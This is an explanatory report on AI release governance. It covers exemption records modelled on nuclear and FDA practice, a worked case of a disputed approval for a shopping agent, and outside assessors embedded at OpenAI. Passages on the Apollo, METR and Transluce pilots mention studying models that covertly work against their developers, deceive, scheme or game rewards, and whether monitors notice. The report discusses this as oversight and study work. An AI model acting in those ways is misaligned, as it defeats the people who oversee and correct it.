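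The separation between applicant and decision-maker suits AI companies, since a product team has at least as much reason as a researcher to want an exemption. The fixed categories suit them less well. An ethics officer can usually tell from a study plan that a project is an anonymous survey of adults, but a launch plan doesn't show how capable a fine-tuned model is, so someone has to test it.

### How device makers decide whether a change needs clearance

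Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must file again before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use has changed in a major way.

The maker decides whether a change meets that standard. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) provides flowcharts for the decision and calls for makers who conclude that they need not file to document their reasoning, which FDA inspectors can then examine. The maker bases its initial decision on a risk assessment, then tests the changed device in the usual way. If the tests reveal an unexpected problem, the maker should reconsider whether to file.

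Under the guidance, makers should compare the new device with the version that the FDA last cleared, even if they have sold several modified versions since. A series of small changes can therefore add up to one that needs a new application. The nuclear rule instead treats the safety report as already including the results of the operator's earlier evaluations, so operators compare each new change with the plant as it now stands. That helps them notice how recent changes interact, but small increases in risk could build up over several decisions. An AI company that compares each release with the last version it fully reviewed should also list every exempt change made since then, so that reviewers can look for interactions too.

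The FDA does not routinely receive a maker's decisions not to file, so it may discover a bad one only at an inspection. The NRC's reports are better in this respect, but a bad decision could still take up to 24 months to reach the NRC.

US law has offered another route since 2022 for medical devices that change often. A maker can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing each time. An AI company's review body could approve a similar plan for, say, monthly adjustments to a model's writing style, with fixed tests and a maximum score on each. An update outside the plan would need its own decision.

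### Where the comparisons break down

The nuclear criteria depend on accidents "previously evaluated" in the safety report. AI companies have no comparable, settled list of accidents with estimates of how often each might happen, so nobody can measure whether a new tool causes "more than a minimal increase" in risk.

The last fully reviewed version can serve as a substitute baseline, but testers' estimates of what it can do will change as their methods improve. Suppose a model completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks in March, when a score of 60 suggested that a model might have reached a dangerous level. In June, staff retest it with better tools and it completes 57, while an updated version completes 58. The difference between the two versions looks negligible, but the company approved the March model based on a score of 40. The company should therefore reopen the original approval before relying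 on it for anything else.

AI companies also release products and rewrite their rules far more often than nuclear operators rebuild a plant. A report every 24 months would cover several generations of models. Anthropic put three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so the rule behind an exemption can change between a model's testing and its release. A monthly report to the board's safety committee, with a single line for most entries, would be more useful.

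The most serious difference is who reads the records. A nuclear operator knows that the NRC may challenge a poor evaluation and that its licence is at stake. No regulator routinely receives AI companies' exemption decisions, apart from the justifications that the EU's code of practice requires in Model Reports. For now, most of the scrutiny would have to come from internal auditors, directors and outside assessors, who would need the company's permission to see the records.

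### What an exemption record should contain

The following record combines the nuclear rule's written evaluation, the research guidance's separation of applicant and decision-maker, and the device guidance's comparison with the last cleared version. The right-hand column shows it filled in for the example of a shopping agent that a company wants to try out with one retailer. In this invented case, the company applies OpenAI's 2025 framework, the March review used only a chat window, and staff have since run the automated tests with the browser and payment tool switched on. The product team wants to avoid repeating the expert tests from March.

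| Field | What to write | Entry for the example release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and identifier | The exact weights, tools and settings | Shopping agent, build 0611, with browser and payment tool, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file |
| Intended use | Who will use it, for what, and within which limits | Up to 200 testers at one office-supplies retailer for four weeks, with purchases only from an approved list of shops and a limit of $500 per order |
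| Kind of exemption | Scope decision, reliance on an earlier review or waiver, and which steps it excuses | Reliance on the March review. Excuses the new weights from repeat expert tests in biology and cybersecurity. Does not excuse the tools from testing |
| Rule relied on | The policy, its version and the clause | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, section 3.2: models fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures |
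| Evidence | A comparison with the last fully reviewed version, with links to the results | Build 0611 completed 33 of 100 dangerous tasks. The March model completed 31 with the same tools. The indicative threshold is 60 |
| Author | The person who prepared the request | The product team's safety engineer, by name |
| Decider | The person who granted it, and the source of their authority | The SAG's chair, by name, under the framework's rule for ambiguous cases |
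| Dissent | Who disagreed, why, and what the decider replied | A security tester thinks a dishonest shop could redirect the browser to a site that is not on the list. The chair accepted this for the trial because of the $500 limit |
| Date | When the decider signed, and when the release begins | Signed 12 June, trial begins 15 June |
| Expiry | The date when the exemption lapses unless someone renews it | 13 July |
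| Triggers for reopening | Events that staff will notice | A new tool, a second partner, a 201st tester, a purchase from an unlisted shop, or a score of 40 or more in a later test |

The entry for the kind of exemption does the most to prevent misunderstandings, because it limits the exemption to one set of tests on one set of weights. Without it, the team might remember the decision as "the SAG said we didn't need a review", and a colleague might later add another tool on that basis.

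The decider has to be a person rather than a department, because only a person can remember what they were asked and explain what they meant. If the exemption depends on a lawyer's interpretation of the policy or a technical expert's judgement, the lawyer or expert should sign a separate line that states the question and their answer. An executive who passes on their opinion should not be able to sign for them.

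The tester's objection in the example concerns fraud, but it belongs in the record because the same weakness could let the agent reach a supplier of dangerous materials. The chair's reply also depends on the spending limit. If the product team later raises the limit to $5,000, readers of the record will see that the chair's reason no longer holds. The team should have listed a higher limit among the triggers, and recording the reply makes such omissions easier to spot.

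#### Shorter records for smaller changes

Most updates do not need eleven fields. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on the payment screen, one line is enough, with the build number, the change, the engineer's name and the review body's standing exemption for such changes. Nuclear operators also keep more detailed records for more important changes.

A weekly list of these lines would also let the SAG's chair see when one product has received ten small exemptions since its last full review, which nobody would notice from the tenth request alone.

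#### Stopping releases that have no record

Someone who never thought about review will not fill in a form, so the company can use the software that makes models available to users to catch the omission. Before switching on a new version for anyone outside the development team, the software should require the number of an approval or exemption and check that it covers the version, the tools and the group of users. An engineer who has forgotten about the review will then find out while there is still time to request one.

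The software can also enforce the expiry date. In the example, it would warn the team a week before 13 July and end the testers' access on that date unless the SAG had renewed the exemption. The company should allow exceptions for products where a sudden shutdown would be dangerous, and keep a named person on call to grant them.

Staff should not be able to edit a record after the person who made the decision has signed it, but they can correct mistakes by adding a dated note underneath. OpenAI lists an uneditable log of AI agents' actions among its possible safeguards, and records of decisions about whether to review those agents should have the same protection.

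Companies should keep each record for as long as the model, or any model derived from it, remains in use. A fine-tuned version may rely on the March review, and a smaller copy of that version may rely on the June exemption. If the company deletes the June record when the trial ends, the reviewer of the smaller copy will not know that the company exempted the weights from expert testing.

### Objections to keeping these records

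#### They would slow releases down

Suppose a company makes 40 updates in a month, of which 36 need a one-line entry and four need a full record. If an entry takes three minutes and a full record takes two hours, the paperwork takes about ten hours. That excludes testing, but the company needs the test results to justify the exemption anyway. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring adds computing overhead of about 20%, and a company that can absorb that can also spare ten hours a month for records.

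Waiting for a decision will usually take longer than writing the record. A team might finish its request on Friday afternoon and find that the SAG's chair is away until Tuesday. Companies can reduce the delay by naming a deputy and setting a time limit for simple cases, but an unanswered request should never count as approved. For an urgent security fix, the decider could grant a waiver by phone and sign the record within 24 hours, as long as the record gives the times of both the call and the signature.

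Some delay is also desirable. Robinson complained that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International. A team that cannot explain in two hours why its release is safe enough to skip a test has good reason to run the test.

#### They would give opponents evidence to use in court

This objection is stronger. A written dissent could be very damaging if the release later caused harm, since a plaintiff could show that the company was warned and went ahead. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on alleged failures to follow internal policies. A detailed exemption record would make such failures easier to prove, so lawyers may reasonably advise staff to write less.

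Without a signed record of an exemption, there is usually still some evidence of what happened. In *Musk v. Altman*, lawyers questioned witnesses about screenshots, a memo that relied on them and conversations from years earlier. A signed record would have been fairer to everyone involved, including Altman if the legal department had given him the answer he described. It would also help a company that wanted to rely on the good-faith exception in California's law.

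A company can limit the risk by keeping entries factual. "The browser test covered 12 shops" is more useful and less embarrassing than "this is probably fine". Lawyers can keep their full advice in a separate, confidential file, while the exemption record names the lawyer and gives the conclusion. Even including those details might weaken the company's claim to confidentiality in some courts, so it should settle the wording before a dispute arises.

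Fear of lawsuits could still discourage people from recording their doubts. If the dissent field is empty in every record, directors should ask the testers privately whether they agreed with the decisions. Directors should also make sure that nobody suffers for writing an objection that later appears in court.

#### They would become a formality

Busy people copy the last exemption form and change the date. Even well-meaning people may do this, because after 30 harmless updates in a row, the 31st looks harmless too. A company could then have complete records without making better decisions than before.

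An auditor can easily measure some warning signs, such as how many records repeat the same evidence word for word, how many the decider signed within a minute of receiving them, and how few requests the review body refused or narrowed. A refusal rate of zero is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the process is failing, since product teams may have learned to send only good requests.

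The best check is to repeat some of the exemption decisions. Each month, an auditor could choose five exempted releases at random and give the files to a tester who had no part in them, who would decide whether each release should have had a full review. If the tester would have reviewed two of the five, the company would need to review those two immediately. Changing the form would not fix the underlying problem, and the company may also need to narrow its standing exemptions or give the review body more staff.

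## How can conflicting accounts of approval be checked?

Even in a company that keeps good records, two people will sometimes disagree about whether a release has been approved. One of them may be thinking of a different version, or may have mistaken a colleague's opinion for an official decision. Somebody then has to work out what the company decided, often a few days before launch and with a senior executive waiting for the answer.

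### Six steps for checking a disputed approval

1. Identify the exact model version and the use in dispute.
2. Turn each account into a claim that could be false.
3. Ask the person who supposedly made the decision.
4. Find records that people made at the time.
5. Check whether that person had the authority to decide.
6. Hold the release until someone with authority has written down the answer.

The hold should start as soon as anyone notices the conflict. It is listed last because it is the last to end.

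Suppose nobody wrote an exemption record for the example release, the shopping agent that a company wants to try with one retailer. On Friday 12 June, three days before the trial, the chief operating officer tells the product's safety engineer that the legal department has exempted the agent from review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The head of legal tells the engineer that the department has not exempted it.

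#### Pinning down the two accounts

The trial will use build 0611, which has a web browser and a payment tool. The engineer asks both executives which build they mean. The chief operating officer has been thinking of "the shopping agent", a project that has had several builds since May. The team added the payment tool only on 9 June, so any earlier legal opinion concerned a different product.

"Legal exempted it" is almost impossible to disprove, because it doesn't name a lawyer, a date or a rule. The engineer therefore asks the chief operating officer for these details. He answers that on 3 June the product team's lawyer decided that the agent could go to the retailer without SAG review, because it was fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold. The engineer can now check his account against calendars and messages, or ask the lawyer.

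The denial needs the same scrutiny. If the head of legal means that nobody in the department discussed the agent, the two accounts conflict. If she means that someone discussed it but gave no ruling, or ruled on an earlier build, both executives could be telling the truth as they understand it.

#### Asking the supposed decision-maker

The engineer should ask the product lawyer directly, as Murati did with Kwon, preferably before the two executives have spoken to him. An open question such as "What did people ask you about the shopping agent, and what did you answer?" is harder to answer misleadingly than "Did you exempt the shopping agent?" If he can answer with a yes or a no, a lawyer who knows that the chief operating officer is waiting may choose the convenient one.

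The lawyer's answer is still only one person's memory. If he gave careless advice, he has a reason to remember it as more guarded than it was.

#### Looking for records

The useful records are those people made before the dispute, such as messages, meeting notes, the SAG's files and the logs that show when each build went live. Toner found the discrepancy over the GPT-4 features by asking for documents. The engineer should read whole threads in the original system, because a screenshot leaves out the messages before and after it. If the company's chat software automatically deletes old messages, she should first ask the IT staff to preserve them.

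In this case she finds a thread from 3 June. A product manager had asked whether "a fine-tune of the March model" needed extra safety measures. The lawyer replied that it ordinarily would not, and that any new tools were a question for the SAG. The manager forwarded only the first sentence of the reply to the chief operating officer, who repeated it in good faith. The head of legal was also right, because her department had not exempted anything.

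If a search finds no record of an exemption, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably staff keep records. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that legal granted an exemption. If staff record 90% of real exemptions, an empty search should lower her estimate to about 9%. If they record only 30%, it should lower her estimate only to about 41%. A rule that staff must record every exemption, however trivial, is therefore worth having even if nobody reads most of the entries, because it makes a missing entry stronger evidence that no exemption was granted.

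#### Checking authority

The company in the example applies OpenAI's 2025 framework, which assigns doubtful cases to the SAG, so a clear "yes" from the lawyer would not have settled the matter. He could interpret the clause on fine-tuned models but not decide whether a browser and a payment tool had made the March reports out of date.

On a busy Friday, the engineer might sensibly check first whether anyone in the legal department can exempt a release. If nobody can, this release isn't exempt, whatever anyone said on 3 June. The interviews and the message search would then explain how the misunderstanding arose, but the release wouldn't have to wait for them.

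An approver's authority is harder to check after a reorganisation. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that OpenAI had moved its preparedness work into other teams and had not said who now signed off on capability assessments. Employees may know, but an outsider can't tell whether the person who signed a particular approval had the authority to do so. With a dated list of the people who may grant approvals, exemptions and waivers, and their deputies, this check would take a minute.

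#### Holding the release

The engineer asks the SAG's chair to put the trial on hold. The chair looks at the test results on Monday and either writes an exemption record or asks for more tests. If the results are as good as the team believes, the retailer waits until Wednesday. Meanwhile, staff could let the testers use the approved March model, if its approval covers them. If build 0611 were already live, the hold would mean withdrawing it until the chair decided.

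Someone who doesn't report to the chief operating officer should separately investigate whether anyone misled the engineer. That investigation can take a month without delaying the product. Records are generally much better evidence of what people wrote than of what they believed. The thread shows what the manager forwarded, but not whether the chief operating officer knew about the second sentence.

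### Controls that make checking easier

The engineer's method worked partly through luck, because the conversation in the thread could easily have taken place by phone and might not have left a written record. Several standing controls would reduce this dependence on luck. Some are already in company policies, while others have only been proposed.

| Control | Status | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
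|---|---|---|---|
| A single register of approvals and exemptions | Proposed; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention one | Whether anyone recorded a decision for this version and use | Whether the decision was sound |
| Release software that refuses a version without a recorded approval | Proposed; not in the framework either | Which approval staff relied on, and when | Whether someone ran a copy of the model elsewhere |
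| Direct board access to the review body | Partly documented at OpenAI, whose board committee has regular contact with safety staff | What the reviewers themselves say they approved | Anything the directors don't think to ask about |
| Internal audit of releases | Documented in general terms at Microsoft; proposed for AI developers more widely | How many releases lack a decision | Whether a technical judgement was right, unless the auditors are experts |
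| An employee's right to a summary of the SAG's recommendation | Documented at OpenAI | What the SAG recommended | What the company's leadership then decided |

A published promise shows that a control exists in written policy, but it is weaker evidence that anyone uses the control. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often employees ask for summaries or how often directors question the SAG.

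There has to be a single register of safety review decisions. If the lawyers, the product team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) each keep their own list, people who consult different lists can honestly give conflicting accounts. OpenAI has promised to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, which would supply many of the entries. The register would also need to include decisions that never reach the SAG, since people are most likely to dispute those.

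A developer's release software can miss launches by its partners. Microsoft ran the GPT-4 test in India, so a check on OpenAI's own servers might not have stopped it. A partner that holds a copy of the weights would have to agree to check the same register before launching anything, and the contract is the natural place to require that.

Board access is most useful when it bypasses the executives whose releases are in question. If the SAG sent each of its decisions to the board's Safety and Security Committee the same day, a director could compare them with what the chief executive said at the next meeting.

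The right to a summary is useful in a dispute because the engineer in the example already knows about build 0611 and can ask for the SAG's recommendation on it. If she learns that there isn't one, she has good evidence that the group never considered the build. OpenAI can limit what it shares when the information is highly sensitive, but even then its reply should confirm whether a recommendation exists.

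### Outside assessors working within OpenAI

All of these controls depend on people whom the company employs or appoints. Outsiders are harder to pressure, but if they receive only a finished model, they can't see how the company came to release it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, similarly argued that many safety risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It added that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

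METR tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that disclosed non-public information only with the companies' approval. The exercise examined companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically rather than at each launch. Periodic checks suit a search for missing approvals, because a release that skipped review would otherwise never prompt an outside test.

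#### What the four pilots cover

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

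| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring too | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
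| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

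Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can disclose whether the restrictions materially affect its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings.

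None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's releases had approval. While doing other work, Transluce might notice a gap in the safety case documents, or METR might find a training run that went ahead despite an alert. Someone checking approvals would need the register, the deployment logs and permission to question the people who made the decisions.

#### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would limit what Apollo could publish in a dispute about approval. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement that the information is true) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

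Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a model went to a partner without reaching the SAG. Apollo could look for proof in the files it can access and publish the finding if it succeeds. Otherwise, it would ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI agrees, the claim becomes the company's own statement, which carries much more weight than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

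The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and employees' mistakes, but it also lets the company decide what happens to any claim that rests on testimony alone. A refusal doesn't prove that the engineer was right, since OpenAI might be protecting a commercial secret. An attestation is only as reliable as the inquiry behind it. If an executive attests that "legal exempted the model" because a colleague told him so, the claim still rests on testimony alone. An attestation should therefore name the person who checked the fact and the records they used.

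Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that, under its wider principles for assessors, OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but nobody can grant a missing approval afterwards, and a company might be tempted to use the time to change its records. An assessor who finds a missing approval should copy the relevant records before reporting it.

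#### Is the access good enough?

OpenAI argues that the pilots give outsiders deep access where it matters. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

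Critics mainly object to that list. If an employee who is not on it approaches the Apollo team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

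The critics have the better case on disputes about approval. Much of what is known about the GPT-4 Turbo exchange comes from a Slack message and a private question to a colleague. An assessor who had no access to Slack and could speak only to approved contacts could have spent four months at OpenAI in 2023 without hearing about it. An employee is also unlikely to report that an executive misstated an approval if the company has to join the conversation. OpenAI's case is stronger on tests of a model's behaviour, because an assessor may learn more from checkpoints and transcripts than from staff.

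EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The public complaint is somewhat reassuring about Apollo's independence, but it also suggests that the final report may not answer its main questions.

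#### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

Before OpenAI made any similar promise, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Altman responded on 12 September, and accounts differ on how much he promised. Mowshowitz reads the response as a pledge to do the same, and NPR calls it a vow. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes him as calling such access "a great idea", which on its own would praise the idea without committing him to it.

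On either reading, the pilots provide less access than employees have. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, and he thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. But he considers them a retreat from the September pledge.

Anthropic's pledge is the stronger commitment, but its value depends on the same practical terms that disappointed OpenAI's critics. An evaluator at Anthropic would need to be able to talk to staff unsupervised, search internal messages and publish unwelcome findings. If Anthropic refused any of these, "employee-level access" would be no more accurate a description of its pilot than of OpenAI's.

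### How employees can report a missing approval

Employees are likely to notice a skipped review long before an outsider does. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its present form in January, gives them two ways to report concerns.

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally updates the employee who made it within 30 days. It checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest, gathers documents and interviews the people involved.

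Reports of an "AI safety concern" lead to a lighter review. The compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may take the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. Its first example of an AI safety concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

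This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's promise in the framework to track and "appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance. An employee who reports that "this model didn't go to the SAG" might get only the lighter review. If the employee instead reports that an executive knowingly gave a false account of an exemption, the allegation sounds like an intentional violation and should lead to interviews and a document search. Anyone reporting a disputed approval would do well to describe both the missing review and the conflicting accounts.

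OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. In a dispute between two executives, however, only a handful of people may know enough to make the report, so its details could identify who wrote it. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith or helps with an investigation.

Employees may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI. The policy does not list private evaluators such as METR as outside authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which remains prohibited unless the law protects the disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer with evidence of a skipped review therefore has clearer protection when talking to a state investigator than to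 a private evaluator, even one working inside the company.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, introduced a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models act in unexpected or concerning ways. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was introducing an internal process for flagging such problems. This process could reveal missing approvals, although it isn't designed to find them. If a report shows that a model was running on a certain day, someone can check whether anyone had approved that use.

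### Breaches that companies report themselves

Anthropic's staff normally report suspected breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic has published a policy on such reports. It considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies when AIWI made the comparison.

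The clearest breaches Anthropic has disclosed are the late evaluations and the changed test it reported in October 2024. Such admissions are good evidence that the breaches happened, because a company has little reason to invent them, but they reveal little about how many others there were. A company that reports three lapses may have worse procedures than one that reports none, or it may have looked harder for them.

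The timing of a disclosure helps to show whether a company is being candid. Koch and two co-authors, one of whom has worked at a frontier developer, point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. They add that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. Self-reporting is most convincing when the company discloses a problem before anyone else could have. By that standard, Anthropic's minor admissions of 2024 are better evidence of candour than OpenAI's account of the far more serious Hugging Face breach.

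### The three dismissed researchers

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni matters for outside checks, which depend on contact between company staff and outside safety organisations. At least two of the three had such contact as part of their work. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October 2026. The researchers published their letter a week later and addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

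OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust but did not give details.

The researchers' accounts differ from one another as well as from OpenAI's:

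- Korbak said the company told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

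Koch sees a pattern in the timing because OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord, which promised outside evaluation, two days before the news broke. The timing is suggestive, but an investigation into leaks could easily have ended that week by coincidence.

OpenAI's claim of "a significant breach of trust" can't be tested until the company says what each person did, when, and which rule it broke. Korbak's defence is also incomplete, because his job could have included talking to METR without allowing him to share everything he did. Comparing his messages with a written agreement on what METR was allowed to see would probably show who is right. Wang's account is the easiest to verify, since email logs should show when she opened the message and when she reported it.

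OpenAI could show this evidence to the Safety and Security Committee without publishing anything confidential. The SAG would be a poor judge because the company's leadership appoints its members. Even complete records might show only that a researcher broke a rule, and the public also needs to know whether concern about safety played a part. To find out, the committee would have to compare these cases with how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.
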